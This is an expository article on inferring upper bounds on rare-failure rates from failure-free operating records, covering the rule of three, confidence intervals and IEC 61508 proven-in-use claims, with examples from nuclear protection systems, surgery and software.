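# Operational service history as statistical evidence of rare-failure safety

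## Service records, failures and exposure

A service history records how much a system has been used in real operation and which failures people observed in that time. Engineers, regulators and manufacturers offer such records as evidence of safety, most often when the record is long and contains no serious failure. They treat past operation as a statistical sample and use it to infer an upper limit on how often the system may fail in future. Software engineers have worked on this method for more than forty years, and it has had some success with the protection systems of British nuclear power plants, according to Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2015). Developers of self-driving cars and AI systems now make similar arguments.

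Suppose that a protection system is meant to shut down a reactor whenever temperature or pressure leaves the safe range, and that it has worked all 1,000 times it was needed. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses would have about a 90% chance of working 1,000 times in a row. The chance would be about 37% for a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, and about 0.004% for one that fails once in 100. So the record is very strong evidence against a failure probability of 1 in 100, weak evidence against 1 in 1,000, and hardly any evidence against 1 in 10,000.

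### What to count

A failure is an occasion when the system does not do what its specification requires. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) imagine a sensor that reports a temperature spike in a chemical reactor when the vessel is in fact cool. The safety function should respond by opening a relief valve, but it does not. Because this failure is not dangerous, it would not count against the software's "safety integrity" under the definitions in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. Yet it is clearly evidence that the software might mishandle a real spike. Assessors therefore need to decide what counts as a failure before they start counting. Otherwise, an unwelcome event could be excluded afterwards.

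Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, and the failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The appropriate unit depends on what the system does. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest a rate over time for a system that actively controls a dangerous process. For an emergency shutdown system, they suggest a probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. They prefer a rate per flight for flight-control electronics, since safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. An aircraft on long routes accumulates thousands of hours in cruise but relatively few take-offs and landings.

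Hours and demands differ greatly for a protection system, which may wait years without having to act and cannot respond wrongly to a demand while it waits. The rules of IEC 61508 reflect this difference. According to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a safety function works in low demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, in high demand mode if they come more often, and in continuous mode if the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. At one demand a year, a single installation would need 1,000 years to collect the 1,000 demands in the example. Records of that size come from tests or from many installations combined, and someone then has to show that the tests resemble real demands or that the installations resemble one another.

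Some equipment needs counts of both operating time and demands. A household fuse carries current continuously and breaks the circuit on demand, and one that has carried current for twenty years may never have had to break the circuit. In its reliability data for American nuclear plants, Idaho National Laboratory treats a pump's failure to start and its failure to run as different events. It gives a probability per demand for the first and a rate over time for the second, using a different mathematical form for each.

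### Two models

For demands, the usual model is the Bernoulli process: a series of independent trials, each with the same failure probability *p*, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is where the figures for the reactor example come from. The chance that the first failure arrives exactly at demand *k* is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ · *p*

and the average wait for it is 1/*p* demands.

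Continuous operation is modelled as a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), and the mean time to the first failure is 1/λ. With one failure expected per 10,000 hours, a system has about a 90% chance of running 1,000 hours without failure. This is almost the same as the Bernoulli figure for 1,000 demands at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, because the Bernoulli process approaches the Poisson process when failures are rare and demands frequent. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a digital controller that seems to run continuously actually samples its inputs hundreds of times a second and reacts to each sample, so its operation is a very long series of small demands.

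Both models are memoryless. If the mean time to failure is 5,000 hours, it is still 5,000 hours after an hour without failure. A clean record therefore changes only how much an observer knows about *p*. After 1,000 successes, *p* itself is the same as it was at the start, and no failure has become "due".

### Random and systematic failure

The models assume a failure probability, which has an obvious source in hardware that degrades. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* reproduces the IEC 61508 definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. After the period of early defects and before wear-out begins, a component's failure rate is roughly constant, as the Poisson model requires.

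Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not because it wears out, and such failures are systematic. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. When the triggering conditions occur, the failure follows with probability 1, according to an ISO technical report quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*. Installing a fresh copy of the program does not help, because it contains the same fault.

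This seems to leave no room for statistics. *Systematic and random error in systems* quotes a note in IEC 61508 that comes close to this view. According to the note, engineers can quantify random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but cannot do the same for systematic failures, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict.

Ladkin's answer uses an urn, the device with which Jacob Bernoulli introduced the mathematics in 1713. A deterministic program runs many times, always from the same initial state. Each run adds a ball to the urn, labelled with the input and coloured white if the output was right or black if it was wrong. Two balls with the same input always have the same colour. The probability of drawing a black ball at random is the share of black balls in the urn. This is an ordinary probability even though the program is deterministic, because chance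 determines which input is drawn.

An assessor needs to know how often the triggering input arrives. Counting demands can give evidence about that even if nobody has found the fault, and even though, as the drafters' note correctly states, nobody can say when the input will arrive.

In an invented example, a program fails on exactly one pattern of sensor readings, which makes up 1 in 2,000 demands at one plant and 1 in 200,000 at another. The probability of failure on a demand is a hundred times higher at the first plant, although the code and the fault are the same. A program's operational profile is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in use. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the idea to work in the 1980s that aimed to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability figures would reflect real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when people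 speak loosely of a product's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They note that operating systems are far more reliable at some sites than at others.

The inputs in the profile do not have to be equally likely. Ladkin uses the urn to show this, correcting a reliability expert who had argued otherwise in 2015 about the figures in IEC 61508. Each ball is equally likely to be drawn, whatever is written on it, so the inference still holds when a few inputs dominate the profile. It does require future inputs to come from the same urn.

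Software reliability figures also face more general scepticism. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance whose authors found no prediction method that deserved confidence. Those methods, however, start from facts about development, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which testers find defects. The urn argument instead needs a count of demands that meets some strict conditions.

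### Four conditions

An inference from past operation to future failures rests on the following:

- The system is the same one. A repair can break this condition, because an attempted fix may introduce a new fault.
- The operational profile is the same. A single new kind of input can break it, if that input happens to trigger a fault.
- The exposures are independent. Memory left over from one run can break this by influencing the next.
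- Somebody detects and records every failure. One failure can hide another, and people overlook things.

Ladkin and Littlewood interpret the second condition strictly, writing that the past and future profiles must be identical, not just similar. Their example is critical software with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a special combination of inputs. The developer knows this combination, but the customer may not. Past logs don't record it because nobody regarded maintenance as operation. In the customer's plant, the combination occasionally occurs during normal operation, and the software then stops doing its job. The two profiles differ only in this input, and the new failure rate depends on how often it occurs.

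A profile can also contain a condition that nobody thought to log. The same paper describes an assessment in which the developer assured the assessors that the software did not depend on GPS signals. It used no location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided relying on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No length of failure-free operation with the signal present could have revealed this dependence.

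Most useful software stores data, which can undermine independence between uses. For example, a function that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store recent readings. These don't undermine independence if the function resets after each use, because the whole sequence of readings can then count as one input. The Linux kernel, however, deliberately leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up to seed random numbers, so even a reboot does not restore a fixed initial state.

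Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, apparently far more than its intended safety use requires. They object that a single trial of an operating system runs from boot-up to shut-down, so everything it receives in between counts as one enormous input, and hardly any such input ever occurs twice. They say it "remains a mystery" how the client could show that future use will match past use. Taken literally, that standard disqualifies the record of almost any complex system. It is realistic for simple protection functions that start from a fixed state, react over a short period and reset, as some nuclear protection systems do. For anything more complicated, the conditions hold approximately at best, and an assessor needs evidence from outside the record to judge how much error the approximation introduces.

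The easiest condition to forget is that failures must be detected. Ladkin imagines a blind person who draws balls from an urn containing only white ones and reports "white" or "black" at random. Half the reports are "black", and they give no information about the urn's contents. In real operation the error is usually the opposite, because a failure that nobody notices is recorded as a success. If staff notice one failure in ten, the true failure rate is ten times the recorded one. If they record no failures, the count gives no sign that anything is wrong.

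### What 95% confidence means

Assume now that all four conditions hold for the reactor's protection system. Its 1,000 clean demands would have had a 5% chance of occurring if the failure probability were about 0.003, and a smaller chance if it were any higher. Statisticians call 0.003 the upper confidence bound at 95%: the highest failure probability that the record does not rule out at that level of confidence. (It is about 3 divided by the number of demands, a shortcut called the rule of three.)

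When a system's failure probability is said to be below 0.003 with 95% confidence, the 95% describes the method used to calculate that range. Over very many uses, the method gives a range containing the true value at least 95% of the time, provided that every assumption behind the calculation is correct. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system's failure probability is below 0.003, because its true value is either inside the range or outside it. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland and colleagues (2016) list this misreading among the common errors. Even specialists write that way, as when Ladkin and Littlewood gloss 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. The 95% accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for a changed operational profile or a missed failure.

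The two readings can differ widely. Suppose there are 100,000 protection systems, of which 99,000 are poor, with a failure probability of 0.004, and 1,000 are good, with 0.0001. Each faces 1,000 demands. About 1,800 of the poor systems and 900 of the good ones have no failures. The method gives every system with a clean record a bound of 0.003, which is wrong for the 1,800 poor ones. They make up less than 2% of all the systems, well within the error rate the method allows, but two thirds of the systems with clean records. If most of the 100,000 had been good, nearly all the clean records would have belonged to good systems, though the records themselves would have looked the same.

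The inspector lacks a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate held before looking at the operating record. With one, the inspector could answer the question about the next demand directly. Littlewood and Strigini, who favour this Bayesian approach, give the expected probability of success as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for an observer who starts in ignorance and then sees *n* successes in *n* trials. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance of failure on the next one is therefore 1 in 1,002. This figure assumes that before the first demand the observer thought a protection system that fails nine times in ten just as plausible as one that almost never fails, and few people who have seen such a system designed and tested would agree.

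## The rule of three and what zero events can show

The bound of 0.003 for the reactor's protection system comes from a short calculation that works for any record without events. With *p* as the probability of the event on one trial, it sets the chance of *n* independent trials without the event to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

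When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 2.996. Rounding this to 3 and dividing by *n* gives the rule of three:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hospital that has performed 300 operations without a certain complication can therefore put the probability of that complication at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. The exact requirement is 299 operations, as *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates. The approximation always errs on the high side, noticeably so for small samples:

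| Uneventful trials | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes 0.01. Its natural logarithm is about −4.6, so the bound is 4.6/*n*. The hospital's bound after 300 operations is therefore 1.5%, and it would need 459 operations to lower the bound to 1%.

Some published tables give the 95% limit as 3.7/*n* rather than 3/*n*. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, calculates a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, object that the lower end is zero, where no error is possible, so the interval has 97.5% confidence.

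For continuous operation, setting the Poisson chance of no failure, e^(−λ*t*), to 0.05 gives a failure rate λ of about 3/*t*. The only approximation here is rounding 2.996 to 3. Slides by NASA (2023) on electronic parts use the same formula with hours added up across devices. If 231 parts each run for 1,000 hours without failure, they total 231,000 device-hours, and the 95% upper bound is 13 failures per million hours. Adding up the hours assumes a constant failure rate. No part in this test has run for longer than 1,000 hours, so the result cannot show whether parts wear out after 5,000.

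### Origins in medicine

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983, in a *Journal of the American Medical Association* article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of its examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no serious reactions in 167 patients. It would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to bring the bound down to the old agent's rate.

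Twelve years later, during the boom in keyhole surgery, some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. This prompted Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) to remind surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They considered it premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole appendectomy "the method of choice" based on a single series. They also pointed out that a small series has a high bound because it contains little information, not because the operation is more dangerous.

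Engineers face the same problem. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) lists reliability engineering and safety certification among the fields where people monitor many components or failure modes and often see no failures.

### When the record contains events

The method also works for a record with *x* events. The bound is then the rate at which *x* or fewer events would have had a 5% chance. In the Poisson model, the corresponding number of expected events over the whole record, μ, solves

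e^(−μ) · (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μˣ/*x*!) = 0.05

With *x* = 0 this is the rule of three again. Physicists use the same limits when they search for rare particles, and the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026) tabulates them. Dividing each limit by the amount of exposure gives the bound on the rate, here for the hospital's 300 operations:

| Events | 95% upper limit on expected events | Upper bound on rate | Observed rate |
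|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.6% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.1% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.6% | 1.0% |

After one complication, the hospital can no longer claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. It can still make the claim with 80% confidence, because a true rate of 1% would produce at most one complication in 300 operations about 20% of the time. To return to 95%, it needs another 174 operations without a complication, for a total of 474.

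American defence programmes sometimes accept the weaker claim from the start. A guide by STAT T&E COE (2013) describes a "three times rule", under which testers run a system for three times its required mean time between failures and allow at most one failure. In the guide's invented example, a drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures flies for 300 hours. If it fails no more than once, the testers conclude with 80% confidence that it meets the requirement.

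Allowing a failure is reasonable because a test that allows none rejects many systems that are good enough. A drone that averages 200 hours between failures, twice the requirement, has only a 22% chance of flying 300 hours without a failure, but a 56% chance of having no more than one. A single failure in a long record is therefore weak evidence that a system misses its target, though it may be enough to defeat the claim that the system meets it.

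Assessors need to choose the length of the test and the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose the hospital plans to stop at 300 operations if there have been no complications, and otherwise to continue to 474 and accept the result if there has been only one. This gives it two chances to claim a rate below 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, it will make this claim about 7.6% of the time, although each test alone has an error rate of 5%.

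### Bounds and best estimates

A record with no failures is most likely when the true failure rate is zero. Breitung and Maes recount a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which somebody called the safety of a set of pipeline joints "absolute" because no failure had ever been reported. This mistakes the observed rate for the true one. The opposite mistake is to treat the upper bound of 3/*n* as the expected rate.

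Whether it is cautious to use the bound as an estimate depends on how the number is used next. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive result in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she really had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives, and so far it had given none. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. With a prevalence of 1 in 250,000, a rate of 0.023% gives a chance of just under 2% that she was ill, while a rate of zero would make the illness certain. Their own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, also drew on what medical experts knew about the test and gives a chance of about 5%. Using the upper bound therefore made the disorder look less likely, which is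 not cautious if the danger is a missed diagnosis.

### The next period of use

If the true failure rate is at the bound of 3/*n*, the expected number of failures in another *n* trials is 3/*n* × *n* = 3, and the chance of at least one is 95%. A clean record, whether of 300 trials or 300 million, therefore does not rule out a failure rate that would cause an average of three failures over the same number of future trials.

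Three is the average at an unfavourable rate, not a forecast. A simple calculation shows how many events could follow a clean period even if nothing had changed. If two equal periods contain *k* events between them and the rate is constant, each event is equally likely to fall in either period, so the chance that all fall in the second is (1/2)ᵏ. This is about 6% for four events and 3% for five. Four failures in the year after a clean one would therefore not be quite enough, by the usual 5% standard, to show that the system had become worse.

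The result matters most when use is growing. Suppose a machine is used 1,000 times in its first year and its yearly use then doubles every year. After three years without a failure, it has a record of 7,000 uses, and the bound on its failure probability per use has fallen from 0.3% to 0.043%. But it will be used 8,000 times in the fourth year, so the bound still allows for 3.4 expected failures that year. After ten years without a failure, the bound on the failure probability is about a thousand times lower than after the first year, but the bound on the next year's expected failures is still about 3. It would have fallen to 0.3 if yearly use had stayed constant, and would settle at about 6 if use tripled every year. The bound on the failure probability keeps falling in all these cases, but the bound on the next year's expected failures falls only if the record grows by a larger proportion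 than yearly use does.

### Adding and comparing bounds

Quigley, Revie and Dawson argue in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that combining such bounds, as people often want to do, makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

Suppose a machine has ten components, any of which can stop it by failing, and each has passed 1,000 independent tests. The 95% upper bound on each component's failure probability is 0.3%. Adding these bounds gives 3% for the machine, which is ten times too high. If every component had a failure probability of 0.3%, each would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all its tests, and the chance of all ten doing so would be about 1 in 10 trillion. The chance that all 10,000 tests succeed depends, to a close approximation, only on the sum of the ten failure probabilities, so the correct 95% upper bound on that sum is 0.3%.

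If one treatment has caused complications and another has not, an analyst may mistakenly compare the first's observed rate with the second's upper bound. This sets a best estimate against something close to a worst case, so the newer and less used treatment almost always looks worse. Quigley and colleagues add that the rule of three has no equally simple form for records with events. The short table of Poisson limits largely solves this problem, because an analyst can use it to calculate the bounds for both treatments in the same way.

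Their alternative is a single best estimate for each record:

- 2/(5*n*) when there have been no events in *n* trials
- *x*/*n* when there have been *x* events

The first formula comes from Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*. They estimate the probability that a repeat of the same size would produce no more events than the original record. They use the minimax criterion, which picks the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected squared error. For large samples, this estimate is close to 2/3. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 2/3 gives *p* ≈ 0.405/*n*, or roughly 2/(5*n*). The rule of three gives a figure about 7.4 times as high.

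Like the rule of three, the formula assumes independent trials with a constant probability. The 2/3 comes from choosing what to estimate and how to penalise errors, and other defensible choices give very different numbers. One method from explosives testing uses 1/2 instead, which gives about 0.7/*n*. Razzaghi (2002), in *On the Estimation of Binomial Success Probability With Zero Occurrence in Sample*, applies the minimax criterion directly to *p*. For 98 mouse fetuses exposed to a low dose of retinoic acid, none of which had a cleft palate, this gives an estimate of 4.6%, which exceeds even the rule of three's upper bound of 3.1%. The Strathclyde formula gives 0.4% for the same record. In process safety, *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011) adds another method to an earlier list of twelve.

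One of the Strathclyde paper's examples shows the danger of ranking treatments by such estimates. A hospital inserted 500 feeding tubes with two complications, an observed rate of 0.4%. It then required a radiologist to check each tube's position on an X-ray, and the next 125 insertions had no complications. The rule of three gives a bound of 2.4% for the new procedure, while the alternative formula gives an estimate of 0.32%, which the authors take to suggest that the risk has fallen. But if the X-rays made no difference, each of the two complications was equally likely to happen with any of the 625 tubes, and the chance that both would fall among the first 500 is 64%. The hospital therefore has almost no evidence that the check helps, and the gap between 0.4% and 0.32% comes mostly from the formula.

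## Proven-in-use claims in safety standards

Several safety standards allow a supplier to cite a clean operating record as part of the case for using a product in a safety function. The most influential is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, and applies to these systems from concept to disposal. Committees in particular industries base their own standards on it.

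Under IEC 61508, every safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Engineers assign the level after analysing what could go wrong with the equipment and how much the function has to reduce the risk. A continuously operating function at SIL 1 must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years). Each higher level divides the permitted rate by ten, so the limit at SIL 4 is one per 100 million hours. A function that acts only on demand must have fewer than one failure per 10 demands at SIL 1, and fewer than one per 10,000 at SIL 4.

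These limits apply to a complete function, including its sensors, processor and valves. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that IEC 61508 sets no such limit for the software alone, because the limits concern random failures and the drafters treat software failures as systematic. For software they recommend development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood consider this odd, because if a function may fail only once in 10 million hours, any software that can make it fail must be at least that reliable, and somebody ought to demonstrate that it is. They know of very few cases in which anyone has done so.

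Under IEC 61508, a supplier who followed the recommended methods takes route 1S. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* contrasts this with route 2S, "proven in use", which is for products that were developed in some other way and have since run for a long time. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes one such claim, which Loebl helped the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examine from 2008 to 2010. A company and its partner wanted to use their software in new American power reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

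### What the supplier has to document

A proven-in-use claim needs an identified version of the product, past conditions of use comparable to the new ones, and failure reporting that would have caught the failures that matter. If the old and new conditions differ, the supplier has to analyse the impact. IEC 61508 doesn't list the relevant differences, but Analog Devices suggests looking at temperature range, clock speed, power supply and the spread of input values.

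Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, uses an invented temperature sensor to show how a careful supplier can still make a mistaken proven-in-use claim. A hundred sensors with version 1.4 of the software have run for just over half a million hours in total without a dangerous failure. A new customer's plant becomes extremely hot for a few hours every day, while the old plants did so only when something went wrong. The sensor's specification covers such heat, so an assessor accepts the two uses as "sufficiently similar", the 2010 edition's test. But the supplier has also had to switch to new peripheral chips, which raise more error signals in the heat. When four signals arrive together for the third time without a restart, they overfill the memory reserved for logging and the software stops. In the old plants, operators always shut down after a hot spell, which restarted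 the software. In the new plant, the sensor fails about every two weeks, some 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

The fault was in the logging software, so the supplier also can't be sure the logs would have recorded such a failure. Once the supplier corrects the fault, the product becomes version 1.5, which has no service history.

In Ladkin's story, the supplier analyses the new version thoroughly and collects another half a million failure-free hours in hot plants. A customer then asks for the sensor at SIL 2, which by Ladkin's estimate requires 3 million hours. The supplier tells the customer to come back in two or three years. A competitor with poorer logs wins the order by offering a SIL 2 sensor immediately. It followed the recommended development methods under route 1S, which requires no operating hours. A supplier therefore has little commercial reason to collect a good record,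 even though the record may be better evidence than the paperwork.

Real suppliers seldom have data as good as this. Engineers discussed Ladkin's example in 2013 on a system safety mailing list, under the heading *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*. Bertrand Ricque, of the French company Sagem, wrote that he knew of no manufacturer in the relevant industries with a solid process for collecting data from users. Some manufacturers relied on counts of units returned for repair, but owners usually throw away a faulty circuit board unless it has something expensive attached. Analog Devices adds that suppliers may count spares in a storeroom as running units, that a backup channel can hide a failure, and that people tolerate software glitches that quickly disappear. All of these errors make the record look better than it should, by adding hours or removing failures.

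In the same discussion, King (2013), an engineer at Rolls-Royce, raised a problem that better reporting would not solve. Operators try to run a plant so that it never needs its emergency functions, and continuous functions spend most of their time in normal conditions, far from the point where safety is at stake. A long clean record may therefore be better evidence of good operating practice than of a good safety function.

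### The hours in Annex D

Annex D to Part 7 of IEC 61508 contains a non-binding table of the failure-free operation needed for each safety integrity level (SIL). The table uses the rule of three, by which 300,000 failure-free hours give 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours. Published versions of the table differ by a factor of ten because they start from different failure rates. Ladkin and Littlewood use the highest rate that each SIL permits, while the original table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, uses the lowest rate in each SIL's band. The figures below are all for 95% confidence.

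| | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per hour must be below | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Failure-free hours needed to show this | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| Failure-free hours in Annex D | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |
| Probability of failure per demand must be below | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Failure-free demands needed to show this | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
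| Failure-free demands in Annex D | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3 in each figure, so SIL 4 takes 460 million hours, or 4.6 billion by Annex D.

Analog Devices gives two possible reasons for the stricter figures. The drafters may have been cautious, or they may have assumed that the product is only one part of a safety function and should account for no more than a tenth of the function's permitted failures. The difference can determine whether a product qualifies. Ladkin's sensor, with half a million hours, qualifies for SIL 1 by the permitted rate but has only a sixth of the hours in Annex D. A supplier whose customer needs a specific failure rate can also calculate the required hours from that rate. A rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band, requires about 5.7 million hours, compared with Annex D's 30 million.

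The figures for demands are the figures for hours divided by 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so the two scales match for a function that has to act about once a year. At that rate, 30,000 installations would need a full year to accumulate 30,000 demands, while a single company with a few plants could accumulate the 30 demands needed for SIL 1.

### An operating system offered for SIL 3

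Ladkin and Littlewood report hearing from assessors that many developers just want to "put in the numbers" from their own operating records and declare their software good for a certain SIL. In their main example, a client has about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to run a continuous SIL 3 function on it. This is only a third of the hours required by Annex D's table, and it gives 63% confidence, not 95%, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The client seems to have more than three times enough hours because the permitted rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires only 30 million.

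The two authors' doubts about matching future inputs to past ones would apply to any number of hours. Yet Annex D describes its approach as "particularly appropriate as part of the qualification of operating systems", a sentence that Ladkin quotes with an exclamation mark. An assessor who is willing to consider the record at all still has to ask:

- How many releases does the total cover? If the client spread the 100 million hours evenly over 40 releases, each has 2.5 million. The upper bound for any one release is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which misses even SIL 2.
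- How long did each run last? Ladkin observes that an operating system hardly ever fails immediately after start-up, since nobody could use one that did. Its failure rate may therefore change as it runs. A record made up of eight-hour working days contains no evidence about the ninth hour, let alone about a controller that runs for a year.
- What was the system doing? An idle hour adds as much to the total as a busy one.
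- How would a failure appear in the logs? Many controllers have a timer that restarts a frozen system, and the log may show only an ordinary restart.
- Can anyone compare the logs with future use? Logged events usually carry clock times, which will never occur again. An analyst has to convert them into intervals between events, because the order and spacing of inputs can trigger a fault.

Ladkin and Littlewood write that statistics alone are rarely enough for software, and that an assessor usually also needs to know the design, the requirements and how well the software meets them. For an operating system, it would help a great deal to show that the safety function uses only a few of its services and that the rest cannot interfere. The assessor would then need a record of only those services, which is much more manageable than a record of everything the system has done.

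### Whether hours count against design faults

Squair (2013) argued on the mailing list that because software failures are systematic, a million hours of operation have no more bearing on safety than a thousand. He imagined a program with a fatal fault that its present environment never triggers. It could run there for a thousand years without a problem, and by the statistical argument it would be safe. He asked why, if the number of hours proves nothing, the program should not be called proven in use after one hour.

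Ladkin's reply was the argument he later illustrated with the urn: chance decides when the triggering input arrives, so failure-free hours do count as evidence, provided that detection is perfect and the operational profile stays exactly the same. Under those conditions, a single hour gives almost no confidence in a low failure rate, while 3 × 10⁷ hours give 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁷. (Ladkin wrote 90% in his message, but his 2015 papers have the correct figure.)

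This answers Squair's example. If nothing in the program's environment triggers a fault, the fault causes no failures, so the program does have a low failure rate there. The service record would mislead only someone who used the program in a different environment, and Ladkin's conditions rule that out.

Squair then made the better point that if the inputs are what matters, hours are only a stand-in for them. One hour may be enough if the inputs hardly vary, and no number of hours may be enough if they are very complex. Ladkin's sensor illustrates this. Suppose that hot spells made up 500 of its half a million hours. The upper bound for the whole record is 3/500,000, or 0.0006% per hour, but the bound for hot conditions is 3/500, or 0.6% per hour. For a plant that is hot every day, the relevant bound is the second, which is a thousand times higher. Even that is too optimistic, because every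 hot spell in the record ended with a restart. An assessor should therefore break down the exposure by operating condition before using it, and above all separate out the conditions in which the safety function is actually needed.

Squair also asked whether 100 hours in each of three environments should count for as much as 300 hours in one. Ladkin replied that they are three separate samples, and that combining them makes sense only for a new environment with the same mix. Squair then suggested that operation in several environments would be more likely to expose different faults than a long time in one. Variety does help in finding faults, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for a fourth environment.

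Daniels and Tudor revived the objection in 2022 with examples in which the chance of failure changes over time. One is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and would fail the next day. A million copies running over the same four years would have collected 35 billion failure-free hours, more than ten times Annex D's figure for SIL 4, and all of them would still have failed together. Another program counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successes.

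Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the conditions of the model and so cannot show that the model is flawed. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, add that behaviour can be deterministic without being predictable. Both points are correct, but they would have done little to help an assessor in January 2020, whose log would have contained no sign that a condition was about to fail. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory. The remaining dispute is over how much real software meets the conditions. Whoever makes the claim should have to show that the software meets them, since a supplier can examine the code for date handling and counters, which cannot be detected from operating hours alone.

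### Safeguards and the third edition

Thomas (2013) proposed four safeguards on the same mailing list, to apply before anyone uses software in a safety-related system:

- Independent auditors certify that the company's processes for recording failures and software changes are good enough to support the claim.
- The company keeps these processes in place, and independent auditors check them every year.
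- The company reports every failure, every software change and every unforeseen change in the operating environment to an independent assessor, who decides whether the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough) is still valid.
- If it is not, the owner either assures safety by other means or withdraws the system until it meets the criteria again.

Thomas wanted the owner to bear the risk that the claim is false. Under his scheme, a product could lose its "proven in use" status. This would have addressed much of what went wrong with Ladkin's sensor, because an assessor would have learned of the first failure in the new plant within weeks, although the scheme would not have prevented that failure. Ricque supported the ideas but thought that the two on auditing would "remain a dream for ever" where no regulator imposed them.

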